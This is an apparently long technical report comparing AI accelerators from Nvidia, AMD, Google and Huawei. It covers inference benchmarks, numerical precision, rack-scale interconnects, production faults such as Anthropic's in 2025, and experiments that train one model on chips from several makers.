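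| Ibarra and colleagues, on InferenceX | Google Ironwood, Nvidia B200 | Qwen3.5 397B; FP8 | About 50 ms per token | 9,364 and 8,903 tokens/s per chip, including prompts | Google and the start-up Inferact for the TPU |
| Zuo and colleagues | Huawei Ascend 910C, Nvidia H100 | DeepSeek-R1; INT8 on Huawei, FP8 on Nvidia | 49 ms and 56 ms per token | 1,943 and 2,172 output tokens/s per chip | Huawei and SiliconFlow; the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program |

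AMD's result is close to Nvidia's, but the model tested, Llama 2 70B, dates from 2023 and is much smaller than today's leading models. Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that AMD submitted nothing for the larger DeepSeek-R1 in that round, although AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* lists the model among its September 2026 results. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that only Nvidia ran all the new tests in April. Google entered its Trillium TPU in April 2025 but no TPU in the next two rounds. Key Context lists only accelerators from Nvidia, AMD and Intel for April 2026, so a buyer considering Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend would have to rely on its own tests or the seller's.

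Small leads on MLPerf don't last. NVIDIA reports that its partner Nebius got up to 2.7 times as many tokens from the same type of GB300 rack on DeepSeek-R1 as in the first submissions six months earlier. AMD reached 93% of the B200's speed on a test new to the suite, and says tuning after the deadline raised this to 108%. Digital Terminal's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves Over 1M Tokens/Sec in MLPerf 6.0 AI Benchmark* notes that MLCommons did not verify the later figure. New hardware can make a bigger difference. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* claims up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput for its Vera Rubin rack.

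Buyers can at least repeat the tests on AMD's systems by following the instructions in *Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026). Principled Technologies' *AMD Instinct GPU MLPerf Inference results* (2026) reports that five submissions from AMD's partners on the MI355X came within 3.5% of AMD's own results.

In the InferenceX test, the Ironwood TPU was about 5% faster than the B200, but SemiAnalysis credits it with 50% more tokens per dollar because it estimates a lower hourly cost for Ironwood, about $1.21 compared with $1.73 for the B200. A buyer that paid the same hourly price for both would get only about 5% more tokens per dollar from Ironwood. Ironwood also took longer to begin an answer, 5.4 seconds on average compared with 3.8 for the B200. At a faster speed of 100 tokens per second for each user, Ironwood cost 19% less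 per token.

The test suited the TPU in other ways. It left out 4-bit arithmetic, in which Nvidia still leads, and it ran prefill and decode on the same chips. With the two stages on separate chips, Nvidia's GB300 rack was about 30% better value than the TPU at medium response times. Google's engineers had also tuned their software for this model and these test settings. One set of changes raised throughput by 9% with four simultaneous requests but lowered it by 5% with eight. The software was still in private beta, so most buyers could not yet repeat the result.

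Huawei's comparison with the H100 also depends on the measure. Zuo and colleagues emphasise throughput per unit of peak arithmetic, where the Ascend produced 1.29 tokens per second per teraFLOPS and the H100 produced 1.10. But memory bandwidth usually limits decode, and the Ascend produced about 610 tokens per second for each terabyte per second of bandwidth, compared with about 650 for the H100. The H100 served more requests at once and would have missed the 50-millisecond limit, so the two chips are probably about equal on this task.

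### Why correct chips give different answers

Two chips can both work properly and still answer the same prompt differently. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can therefore store only even numbers:

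(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

In the first line, 257 is halfway between two numbers that BF16 can store, and the standard rule rounds it to 256 both times. AI chips usually add in 32 bits, which makes these errors much smaller. But each output of a matrix multiplication can be a sum of thousands of products, and chips differ in how they divide that sum among their arithmetic units. Even a single chip may add the products in a different order when the batch size changes.

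Converting a model to a shorter number format causes larger differences. INT8 has 256 evenly spaced values, so one very large number in a group widens the gaps between them. If the largest number is 127, the gap is 1 and 0.4 rounds to 0, whereas a largest number of 1.27 gives a gap of 0.01 and 0.4 stays 0.4. Zuo and colleagues therefore transformed the model's weights to spread out extreme values, then chose a separate scale for each token and each channel of weights.

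Compilers can also change results by switching numerical precision, as one did on Anthropic's TPUs. Suppose a model gives two candidate tokens scores of 12.50 and 12.47. At 32 bits the first is higher, but in the 16-bit format BF16 both round to 12.5, so parts of a program that use different precision may choose different tokens.

Once one token changes, all the later text can change too, so engineers can't require identical answers. For single operations, they usually accept a result if:

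|new result − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|

The constants depend on the number format. PyTorch's default for r is 1.6% in BF16 and about 0.0001% at 32 bits, and its default for a is 0.00001 in both. A BF16 result can therefore differ from a reference value of 2 by about 0.032 and still pass. The reference can be a slow, high-precision calculation on an ordinary processor. If the trusted chip differs from the reference by 0.5% and the new one by 0.6%, there is probably no problem, but a difference of 5% suggests a bug. Anthropic used a similar check on its compiler bug and found that the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

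To test a whole model, engineers can run it on both chips with the same text and compare the probabilities for each next token, so that one different token choice doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. They can then compare scores on tests of ability. MLPerf bases its tolerance on such scores, and AMD's Llama 2 submissions had to reach 99.9% of the reference score.

A buyer that sets a tolerance for test scores has to allow for chance. A score of 72% on a single run of 200 questions has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect a one-point loss. For this reason, Zuo and colleagues ran each of their two competition-mathematics tests 32 times. They compared DeepSeek-R1 in INT8 on Ascend with DeepSeek's own service on 16 tests. The Ascend version scored lower on 11 and higher on 5, with differences from −0.7 to +2.1 points. Chance could easily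 produce that pattern, so the conversion probably did little harm, though a loss of a few tenths of a point could have gone unnoticed.

### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's 72-chip rack

Adding chips is easy if they hardly need to communicate. When eleven AMD servers ran Llama 2 70B, speed per server averaged 92% of what a single server reached alone, according to Principled Technologies. But that model fits on one MI355X chip, so each server can run its own copies.

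DeepSeek-R1 is a much harder test. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token uses only eight of them. When the experts are on different chips, the chips must send tokens to the right experts (dispatch) and then collect the results (combine) in each of these layers.

Huawei built CloudMatrix 384 with fast links between all its chips, which suits this traffic. The table compares it with Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which uses B300 GPUs. The totals are the published figures for one chip multiplied by the number of chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates 23 megawatts for about 42 CloudMatrix systems, and the table's power figure for CloudMatrix is calculated from that estimate. The power figure for Nvidia assumes two kilowatts per GPU.

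| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 Ascend 910Cs | 72 B300s |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Cables | Copper inside racks, optical between them | Copper |
| Link speed per chip, each way | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Link speed of all chips | 154 TB/s | 65 TB/s |
| Memory bandwidth of all chips | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic | About 290,000 teraFLOPS | About 180,000 teraFLOPS |
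| Power | About 550 kW | About 140 kW |

Like Nvidia's rack, CloudMatrix lets all its chips send data at full speed at once. Huawei gets a larger total bandwidth by using more than five times as many chips and about four times as much power. A job that fits on 72 B300s has faster links on the Nvidia rack. A larger job must send some of its traffic over Nvidia's much slower network between racks, whereas CloudMatrix keeps its speed up to 384 chips. Zuo and colleagues report that moving data between CloudMatrix servers, rather than within one, reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

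They also measured dispatch and combine across 256 dies. Dispatch took 152 microseconds on CloudMatrix and 194 on Nvidia H800s, while combine took 149 on CloudMatrix and 360 on the H800s. The H800s were in separate servers connected by a slower network, so the test doesn't show how CloudMatrix would compare with an NVL72. The data rate for dispatch on CloudMatrix fell from 71 to 54 gigabytes per second as the number of dies rose from 8 to 256, which the engineers describe as a bottleneck in their software.

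In another test at Huawei, described in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod*, Xiao, He and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek on 288 dies, or 144 chips, and got 2,400 tokens per second per chip at about 50 milliseconds per token. Every prompt and answer was 2,000 tokens long, and the chips finished all the prefill work before decode began. The model also guessed one extra token at each step, and the guess was right about 90% of the time. A step took 95 milliseconds and produced 1.9 tokens on average, which works out to about 50 milliseconds per token. At the 70% success rate that Zuo and colleagues assumed, the delay would be 56 milliseconds per token and the speed about 2,150 tokens per second per chip.

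In the same test, dispatch averaged 234 microseconds but sometimes took as long as 1,231, and combine averaged 312 but reached 2,939. The dies must wait for one another at these points, so a delay on one can hold up all the rest. A test on a single server might not show this problem.

Xiao and colleagues also describe a production service on 16 servers, with prompts averaging 13,000 tokens. Users waited 0.9 seconds for the first token and 34.8 milliseconds for each later one. This is better evidence of how the system handles real work, but the engineers don't report tokens per chip, so a buyer can't calculate what the service cost to run.

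### A long run under failures

Short tests rarely include a hardware failure. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a server with eight chips would have a failure about every 228 days, while a cluster of 10,000 would have one about every four hours. A buyer planning a large cluster therefore has to run many chips for a long time, and can learn more by deliberately causing failures, such as by disconnecting a link.

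Hangs, in which a program waits forever for data from another chip, are harder to detect than crashes. Huawei's service sends regular signals that the main program can answer only if it is still making progress. The transfer of the KV cache from prefill to decode runs separately, so the service also sends dummy data over that route. If the dummy data arrives late, the decode chips are overloaded, and if none arrives, the link has failed.

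At first, Huawei restarted a whole group of servers after any failure. Its engineers later made prefill and decode recover separately. Now, after a brief network fault, all the chips go back one step and repeat it. After some memory faults, the system stops using the damaged area, which may lose a few requests but keeps the rest running. Xiao and colleagues report no failure rates or recovery times for these methods, so a buyer would have to measure them.

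### Live traffic and Anthropic's faults in 2025

Faults can reach users even after careful tests. Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations on its Claude models, had engineers check answers by hand, and released changes to a small group of users first. Three faults still reached its fleet of chips from several vendors in August 2025.

A routing error that began on 5 August sent 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer prompts. On 29 August a routine change in how the system shared out its work made this worse, and in the worst hour 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. The system tended to keep each user on the same server, so some users got many bad answers and others none.

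The other two faults were on TPUs. On 25 August Anthropic introduced a wrong setting that sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September. New code for choosing tokens also exposed the compiler bug described earlier. Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Haiku 3.5 and removed the code from that model on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but removed the code there as well.

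Anthropic gives several reasons its tests missed the faults. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so test scores barely changed. The evaluations were also noisy. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the mix of complaints from different platforms looked random. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's routing change.

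A trial on a small share of live traffic can also miss rare faults by chance. If a fault spoils one answer in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 requests has only a 63% chance of containing at least one bad answer, and somebody still has to notice it. Recording which chip and software version produced each answer would let engineers compare complaints between platforms.

Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also decided to run quality checks continuously on its live systems and to build better tools for investigating users' reports. Continuous checks matter most for faults like the routing error, which arose in the live system and could have been missed by any test of a chip on its own.

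### Do four Ascend 950s equal one GB300?

A buyer that knows a chip works must still decide how many to order. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company's allocation of 16,000 Huawei accelerators was equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Cunningham tested this claim with a model of both makers' systems.

| Measure | Ascend 950DTs needed to match one B300 | Basis |
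|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 | Modelled estimate, in line with the specifications |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | About 5 | Specifications |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic | 6.75 | Specifications |
| Inference | 3–5 | Modelled estimate |
| Training | 8–10 | Modelled estimate |

The two-to-one memory ratio applies only to the best version of the Ascend 950. The 96-gigabyte 950DT has a third of the B300's memory capacity, and the 950PR has a fifth of the B300's memory bandwidth. A four-to-one ratio would therefore be optimistic for a 950PR running decode.

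For inference the claim is plausible. In an InferenceX test that Cunningham cites, a GB300 rack processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per GPU. His model gives 16,000 Ascends a theoretical capacity of 6.9 trillion tokens a day, or about 430 million per chip, so one Nvidia GPU matches about 2.5 Ascends. Allowing for downtime and uneven demand lowers the Ascends' capacity to 3.1–4.8 trillion and raises the ratio to 3.7–5.7. But he makes no such allowance for the Nvidia rack, which was tested with shorter prompts and software optimised for Nvidia's chips, so a fair comparison might favour Huawei somewhat more. Huawei scheduled the 950DT only for the last quarter of 2026, so buyers have had little time to check the estimate against real systems.

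Training depends more on arithmetic, where the gap is already about fivefold on paper, and large Ascend clusters also seem to use less of their peak performance. Cunningham assumes an MFU of 30% for Huawei, based on one of Huawei's own training runs. If the Nvidia cluster reached 45% and made progress 95% of the time, compared with 80% for Huawei's, the gap would be about ninefold (5 × 1.5 × 1.19). The Nvidia figures and the 80% are only illustrative, but under similar assumptions the gap in practice would be eightfold to tenfold. A developer would then need 32,000 to 40,000 Ascends to replace 4,000 GB300s for training, at least twice as many as Liang's ratio implies.

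## Experiments that train one model on several makes of chip

A developer that can't get 4,000 GB300s or 40,000 Ascends may still get some of each, and mixed-vendor training would let it use both in one run. Most of the published attempts come from Chinese laboratories, which have the strongest reason to try. The published results show that chips of different makes can train one model together, sometimes with little loss of speed. It is harder to tell how much a developer gains, because the baselines used to judge the mixed clusters differ widely between experiments.

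### Three obstacles

Different makes of chip have different strengths. In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 billion weights on four types of chip, labelled A to D. Chip D has more than one and a half times the peak speed of Nvidia's A100, but only 32 gigabytes of memory. Chip A is slower than the A100 but has 96 gigabytes. In runs on 256 chips of a single type, each chip A processed 137 tokens per second and each chip D only 99.5. Chip D's memory was too small to hold all its data, so some had to be kept in the memory of the server's ordinary processor (CPU).

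To see the effect unequal speed can have, suppose a cluster has eight fast chips that each do 4 units of work a second and sixteen slow ones that each do 1.

| Arrangement | Units of work per second |
|---|---|
| Fast chips alone | 8 × 4 = 32 |
| All 24 chips, with equal shares of the work | 24 × 1 = 24 |
| All 24 chips, with shares in proportion to speed | 32 + 16 = 48 |

If every chip gets an equal share of the work, the fast chips wait for the slow ones, and the cluster runs slower than the fast chips would alone. Giving each fast chip four times as much work as a slow one doubles the cluster's speed to 48 units. But if the overhead from mixing chips takes up a third of the time, the speed falls to 32 units, which the fast chips would reach alone. Slow chips speed up a run only if the share of time lost to overhead is smaller than their share of the combined speed. If they supply 5% of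 that speed and mixing takes up 10% of the time, the run is faster without them.

Another obstacle is that Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, cannot exchange data with AMD's, RCCL. The usual workaround is a library such as Gloo, which copies data from the chip to the server's main memory, sends it to the other server, and copies it onto the other chip. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that these copies took more than 3.8 times as long as copies within the chips' own memory.

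HetCCL, their communication library, avoids the detour. The sending chip puts the data in a buffer in its own memory, and the network cards move it directly into the other chip's memory. The CPUs only manage the transfer. This works across makes because the same kind of network connects the servers, even though the links inside them differ. HetCCL moved data between an Nvidia chip and another maker's more than six times as fast as Gloo did.

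Adding numbers from different makes of chip is harder than moving them, because each make needs its own code to do the addition. HetCCL delivers the numbers to several chips of one make, and that maker's library then adds them up, which requires extra communication. An operation that only gathers data ran at 86–98% of the speed of the slower maker's own library, but one that also adds the data reached at most 71%.

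Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, linked the two companies' chips in much the same way. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, and AMD's, RCCL, have similar commands, but training still hung frequently during development and took a lot of debugging to stabilize.

The last obstacle is that different chips round numbers differently. Tang and colleagues measured the effect by training a model with 20 billion weights for 300 steps on each of their chips and on the A100, using the same data. They compared the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The average difference from the A100 ranged from 0.4% for chip A to 1.2% for chip D.

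All four chips stayed within the researchers' own limit of 1.5%, but this average doesn't show whether the loss was higher or lower. Small random differences in both directions are probably harmless, but a loss that stayed 1.2% higher would mean a worse model.

### Splitting the work

Developers divide a training run in three main ways, and usually combine them.

| Method | What each chip or group of chips gets | What they exchange | Can it cross between makes? |
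|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and part of the batch | Changes to all the weights, once per step | Yes, but the chips must add numbers across makes |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of each large matrix | Partial results, several times per layer | Rarely practical, because it needs very fast links |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some consecutive layers of the model | The results of one group's last layer | Yes, most easily |

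Tang et al. and Hu et al. use only pipeline parallelism between chips of different makes. Each group of layers, called a stage, runs on chips of one make, and the maker's library handles data and tensor parallelism within the stage. Wang et al. also tested data parallelism between makes.

Pipeline parallelism sends more data as the batch grows, so it doesn't always move much less than data parallelism. In the model with 100 billion weights, the results that one stage passes to the next take up about 67 megabytes for a sequence of 4,096 tokens. A batch of 2 million tokens would send about 34 gigabytes forward across the boundary between two makes and a similar amount back, while a batch of 8 million would send about 137 gigabytes each way. With data parallelism, the two makes would have to combine about 200 gigabytes of changes to the weights for either batch. The more reliable advantages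 of pipeline parallelism are that no numbers have to be added across makes, and that a chip can send the results for one sequence while it works on another.

The drawback is idle time. At the start of each step, the later stages wait for the first results to reach them, and at the end the earlier stages run out of work. If every stage takes equally long:

time per step = (b + s − 1) × t

Here b is the number of pieces in the batch, s the number of stages and t the time a stage takes to process one piece. With 128 pieces and 16 stages, the chips are idle about 10% of the time. With 56 stages, they are idle 30% of the time unless the developer also increases the batch.

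In Tang and colleagues' system, a program called a planner assigns layers to chips, using measurements of how long each type of chip takes to process a layer. It tries different numbers of model copies and stages, and different ways to split the matrices. For each combination, it looks for a division of the layers that gives all the stages similar running times, and it rejects any plan that doesn't fit in memory. It then estimates the time per step with a fuller version of the formula above and picks the fastest plan. Chips with more memory go at the front of the pipeline, because the early stages store intermediate results for more sequences at once. In three test cases, the search took 0.6 to 12 seconds.

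In the 24-chip example, a planner would give the fast chips 24 layers of a 36-layer model and the slow chips 12. In one very similar experiment, Wang and colleagues used eight Nvidia A800s (a version of the A100 for the Chinese market) and sixteen chips from another maker. The A800s got 26 layers and the other chips 10, which suggests that each A800 was about five times as fast.

Layers are a coarse unit for balancing work. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ETH*, give the example of a 40-layer model split into eight stages of five layers, where moving one layer changes a stage's work by 20%. Extra layers also need extra memory, which a faster chip may not have. Huawei's Ascend 910B2 is about 1.2 times as fast as the 910B3, but both have 64 gigabytes of memory.

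Yu and colleagues' system, ETH, therefore also balances the amount of text by setting up several pipelines, each with a copy of the model, and giving the faster ones a larger part of the batch. If the eight fast chips formed one pipeline and the sixteen slow ones another, the fast pipeline would get 683 sequences from a batch of 1,024 and the slow one 341. Moving one sequence between them changes either pipeline's work by less than 0.3%, and neither needs more memory to take a larger share.

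However, the pipelines have to combine their changes to the weights after every step, the operation HetCCL does least well across different makes of chip. The pipelines may also have split their matrices differently, so ETH first has to rearrange the changes into matching blocks.

### What the mixed runs achieved

The table lists the main experiments. Two of the baselines use the same chips as the mixed run, so they don't show whether mixing was worthwhile.

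| Experiment | Chips in the mixed run | Model | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 768, of three types | 100 billion weights | Sum of three runs on 256 chips of one type | 90% of the baseline's speed with the same batch, 109% with a batch three times as large |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,024, of four types | 100 billion weights | Sum of four runs on 256 chips of one type | 77% with the same batch, 104% with a batch four times as large |
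| Hu and colleagues | 8 Nvidia H200s and 8 AMD MI325Xs | Llama 8B and Qwen2 7B | 8 H200s | 98% and 94% of the baseline's throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 or 16 A800s, with twice as many chips from another maker | Llama 3B and 8B | The same mixed chips, linked by Gloo | Steps 9% and 17% shorter |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 A800s and 16 chips from a third maker | Llama 8B | 16 A800s | 56% more throughput |
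| Yu and colleagues | 4 to 1,024 Ascends, of two models at a time | 350 million to 175 billion weights | Two other planners on the same chips | 1.2 to 2 times as fast |

Tang and colleagues describe their results above 100% as "superlinear". A mixed cluster can exceed the combined speed of its chips run separately, because one type of chip can make up for another's weakness. Chip B has too little memory for this model, so on its own it discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. In a mixed pipeline, chip A takes the early stages, which need the most memory, so chip B can keep its intermediate results. The best mixed run was 16% faster than the combined speed of the separate runs.

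But some of the gain probably comes from the larger batch. The run on chip A alone had 16 stages and four copies of the model, and each copy processed 128 sequences per step. If the mixed run on 1,024 chips also had four copies, and each type of chip kept its usual way of splitting matrices, it would have had 56 stages. Its chips would then have been idle 30% of the time, compared with 10% for chip A alone. That would reduce the mixed run to about 78% of the baseline, close to the measured 77%.

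Quadrupling the batch would cut the mixed run's idle time to about 10%. It would also cut chip A's idle time to about 3%, but the baseline still uses the smaller batch. Some of the 4% advantage on 1,024 chips could therefore disappear if both runs used the same batch per copy. A developer also can't keep enlarging the batch, because beyond some size the model learns less from each token.

The slowest chips may add very little speed. Separate runs on chips A and B processed a total of about 71,800 tokens per second. A mixed run that added 256 of the much slower chip C, with the same batch, processed about 74,900, only 4% more. Chip C probably added somewhat more than this, since a run on A and B together would also have lost some speed.

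In another test, with 384 of chip A and 1,024 of chip B, the largest slowdown came from removing the planner's uneven division of layers, after which each step took 26% longer. Sending data through the CPUs instead of directly between chips added only 10%, even though direct transfers were on average almost ten times as fast. In a large model, the chips spend so long calculating that much of the data transfer can happen at the same time.

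Hu and colleagues don't specify whether the 98% in the AMD and Nvidia experiment refers to throughput per chip or in total, which matters because the mixed cluster had sixteen chips and the baseline had eight. If it is per chip, the mixed cluster had nearly twice the total throughput of the eight H200s. If it is the total, sixteen chips did less work than eight, and adding the AMD chips was pointless. The first reading is much more likely, since the researchers divided the layers to maximise throughput per chip.

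If so, the mixed system should be compared with the average of the two makes. AMD's chips alone reached about 97% of Nvidia's speed on Llama 8B and 92% on Qwen2 7B. A perfect mixture would therefore have reached 98.7% and 96.1%, so mixing reduced speed by only about 0.5% and 2%. The result is impressive, but the test was easy because the chips were nearly equal in speed, there was only one server of each make, and the models were small. The H200s alone also ran as a two-stage pipeline, which such small models may not have needed, so another layout might have been faster.

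Wang and colleagues' comparison with Gloo shows that a better communication library speeds up a mixed cluster, but not that the cluster was faster than its A800s alone. In the run with eight A800s, the other sixteen chips processed 10 of the 36 layers, or about 28% of the work. If the overhead from mixing was more than 28%, the A800s would have been faster without them.

Their experiment with a third maker's chips is more informative, because it includes runs on each make alone. If mixing didn't slow training, 16 chips of each make should have had about 95% more throughput than 16 A800s. They had 56% more, or 80% of the two makes' combined speed. By the same calculation, a smaller cluster with eight of each make reached 95%, and a larger one with 32 of each reached about 60%. Mixing may not be the reason for this decline. The batch stayed the same size, so each chip had less to do between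 exchanges as the cluster grew, which would slow a cluster of only A800s too. Testing a single-make cluster of 32 or 64 chips would have separated the two effects, but Wang and colleagues didn't do this.

Each of Yu and colleagues' clusters combines two kinds of chip from a single maker, either two models of Huawei's Ascend 910B or Nvidia's A100 and RTX 3090. Chips from one maker can use the same software stack and communication library, so ETH has to handle unequal speed and memory but largely avoids the other two obstacles. ETH could directly benefit a developer that wants to keep its old chips in use when it buys new ones from the same maker, but a developer that wants to combine Nvidia with Huawei would still need something like HetCCL.

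One of their tests is still relevant to mixing makes. On the Nvidia clusters, they tried giving each type of chip its own pipelines, as would be natural with chips from two makers. This layout was as fast as ETH's preferred one for two of the five models, but ETH's was 17–36% faster for the other three. Keeping makes in separate pipelines may therefore slow training for some models but not others.

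### Looser links between clusters

Chips of different makes can also train one model without exchanging data at every step. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Di-PS*, let each cluster train its own copy of the model for a while and then exchange weights with a parameter server, a central store that runs on CPUs. The cycle works as follows:

1. A cluster gets the current weights from the server and trains alone for a set number of steps, such as 64.
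2. It sends its new weights to the server.
3. The server waits briefly in case other clusters are also ready, then calculates how far each cluster has moved from the server's current weights.
4. It ignores any change that is abnormally large and averages the others, giving more weight to clusters that have processed more tokens.
5. It updates its own weights and sends them to the clusters that took part.

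The average in step 4 is:

average change = (T₁ × Δ₁ + T₂ × Δ₂ + …) ÷ (T₁ + T₂ + …)

Here T is the number of tokens a cluster has processed and Δ is its change to the weights. Suppose one of the server's weights is 1.00. One cluster has lowered it to 0.90 after 3 million tokens, and another to 0.98 after 1 million. The average change, weighted by tokens, is −0.08. The server multiplies this by a learning rate, which was 0.7 in the controlled tests, so the new weight is 0.944. The full method also limits the size of the total change and carries over part of earlier changes.

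Fast clusters don't have to wait for slow ones, but a slow cluster may return changes calculated from old weights, which can ruin a training run. In a test with a model of about a billion weights, an earlier method that also let clusters work at their own pace failed to train the model properly. Di-PS succeeded, which Li and colleagues attribute to its check for abnormal changes.

This arrangement avoids most of the communication problem between makes, because each cluster uses its maker's own library internally and sends only finished weights over an ordinary network. The chips' arithmetic can still differ, but results from different makes no longer have to be combined within a single step. The main limitation is that every cluster must have enough chips to train the whole model by itself. A very slow cluster may also contribute nothing, because the server discards its outdated changes.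 Li and colleagues saw this in early small-scale experiments, when some clusters were more than 100 times as fast as others.

They used Di-PS to train a model with 100 billion weights on 2.3 trillion tokens. The run lasted 33 days and used up to 10,112 chips in nine clusters. In the slowest clusters, an exchange of weights with the server took about 440 seconds: 195 to send the weights, 110 for the server's update and 135 to receive the new ones. Exchanges happened about every two hours, so they took up about 6% of those clusters' time.

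The 6% overhead that Li and colleagues report measures only the time spent on exchanges. It would not include any loss from old weights making the clusters learn less from each token, and they did not train the same model in a single cluster for comparison. It also leaves out slow calculation within each cluster. By the usual rule of thumb, the run needed about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about 15% of what all nine clusters could have done at peak speed in 33 days. Their actual MFU was higher, because clusters joined and left during the run, but 15% is low enough to show that the 6% is only part of what the developer lost.

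The nine clusters probably included chips from more than one maker. Li and colleagues identify the clusters only by letter, but judging by the specifications, six had chips with a peak speed of about 370 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, two had chips of about 220, and one had chips of 512. Tang and colleagues, some of whom work at the same laboratory in Shanghai, also list a 512-teraFLOPS chip in their study of chips from different makers. However, three models from one maker would also fit these figures.

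Loose links between clusters also limit the effect of failures. One newly built cluster failed 31 times in the 33 days, and the others kept training each time. If all nine had been in a single pipeline, any of those failures could have stopped the whole run.

The controlled tests of Di-PS are weaker evidence about mixing makes of chip, because they used only Nvidia GPUs. One set combined several generations, from the RTX 2080 to the H800. Others used identical H800s, with artificial delays to imitate slower chips. Di-PS was 1.3 to 4.7 times as fast as a method in which all the clusters wait for one another. Adding a delay doesn't change how an H800 rounds numbers or what software it runs, so the tests with delays simulate only differences in speed.

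Most of the experiments were also too short to show how good the finished model would be. Hu and colleagues found almost identical loss curves for AMD chips, Nvidia chips and a mix of the two over 500 steps. Yu and colleagues found differences of about 0.1% over 2,000 steps with a model of 70 billion weights. If that test used the same batch size as their speed tests, it covered about 4 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the production run with Di-PS. Tests this short would reveal a serious bug but could miss small errors that build up over a full run.

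The model from the production run scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on all seven tests that Li and colleagues report, so the method can produce a capable model. But the two models differ in size and training data, so the scores don't show whether ordinary training would have produced a better one.

A controlled test with a 14-billion-weight model is closer to a fair comparison. The model was trained on sixteen simulated clusters, with Di-PS and, separately, with an exchange at every step. The Di-PS version scored higher on a reasoning test (72.6% against 69.4%) but lower on general knowledge (76.1% against 77.1%) and reading comprehension (68.2% against 70.3%). These mixed results show no clear sign of harm, but a loss of a point or two remains possible.

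## Reports of full training runs on chips other than Nvidia's

A developer that can get enough chips from a second source can train a whole model on them, without mixing chips from different makers. Google has done this for years with its own TPUs. In China, Huawei, Ant Group and Meituan have each described training a large model on chips that US export controls don't stop them from getting.

Reports linking a model to a chip other than Nvidia's, such as Huawei's Ascend, may refer to pre-training, post-training or only inference (running the trained model). Pre-training starts from random weights, trains the model to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text, and usually takes most of the computing power. Post-training adjusts the resulting weights, for example to make the model better at following instructions or writing code.

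### What a developer's report can show

If a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can test how good the model is. But no established method can identify from the weights which chips the model was trained on, so claims about the training hardware usually depend on the developer's word.

It is also hard to prove that a developer started from random weights. In July 2025 Reuters reported that an anonymous group had found similarities between the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and those of an Alibaba model. Huawei's laboratory denied basing its model on another company's model. The Pangu models discussed below are different ones, but it is also hard for readers to verify that their training started from random weights.

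Reports also leave out work done before the final run. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report (2024) is unusually open about cost. It gives a total of 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, and states that this excludes earlier research and experiments. A developer that abandoned three runs before completing a fourth could likewise report the cost of the fourth alone.

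A reader can sometimes work out a missing number from the others:

days of training = 6 × weights used per token × tokens ÷ (chips × peak operations per second × MFU × 86,400)

This works if the report omits either the length of the run or the utilisation. If it omits both, a reader can only try plausible values.

### Google's Gemini models

Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models on TPU v4 chips in several data centres, according to its 2023 technical report. Its report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes training on several groups of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, and the model card for Gemini 3 Pro also names TPUs. These models were among the strongest of their time, so frontier training does not require Nvidia's chips.

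The reports also describe how to keep such a run going. For the first Gemini models, Google kept spare copies of the weights in the chips' memory so that it could restore them after a failure without reading from slow storage. Goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on useful new training steps, rose from 85% to 97% in its largest job. Goodput and MFU multiply, so a run that reaches an MFU of 40% while it is working, with a goodput of 97%, gets about 39% of the chips' peak over the whole period.

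Some faults don't stop the run. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google repeated 0.25% of the steps because it suspected silent corruption, and 6% of those repeats confirmed a hardware fault. That is about one step in every 6,700.

Google has advantages that an ordinary buyer lacks. It designs the chip, the network and the compiler, runs the data centres, and can change its next TPU to suit the models it plans to train. A company that rents TPUs benefits from this work but has much less control over it. Google's reports give no total cost, so they don't show whether TPUs were cheaper than Nvidia GPUs would have been. Gemini's success is of little use to most Chinese developers, because Google's recent TPUs exceed the US performance limits for export too.

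### Huawei's Pangu Ultra models

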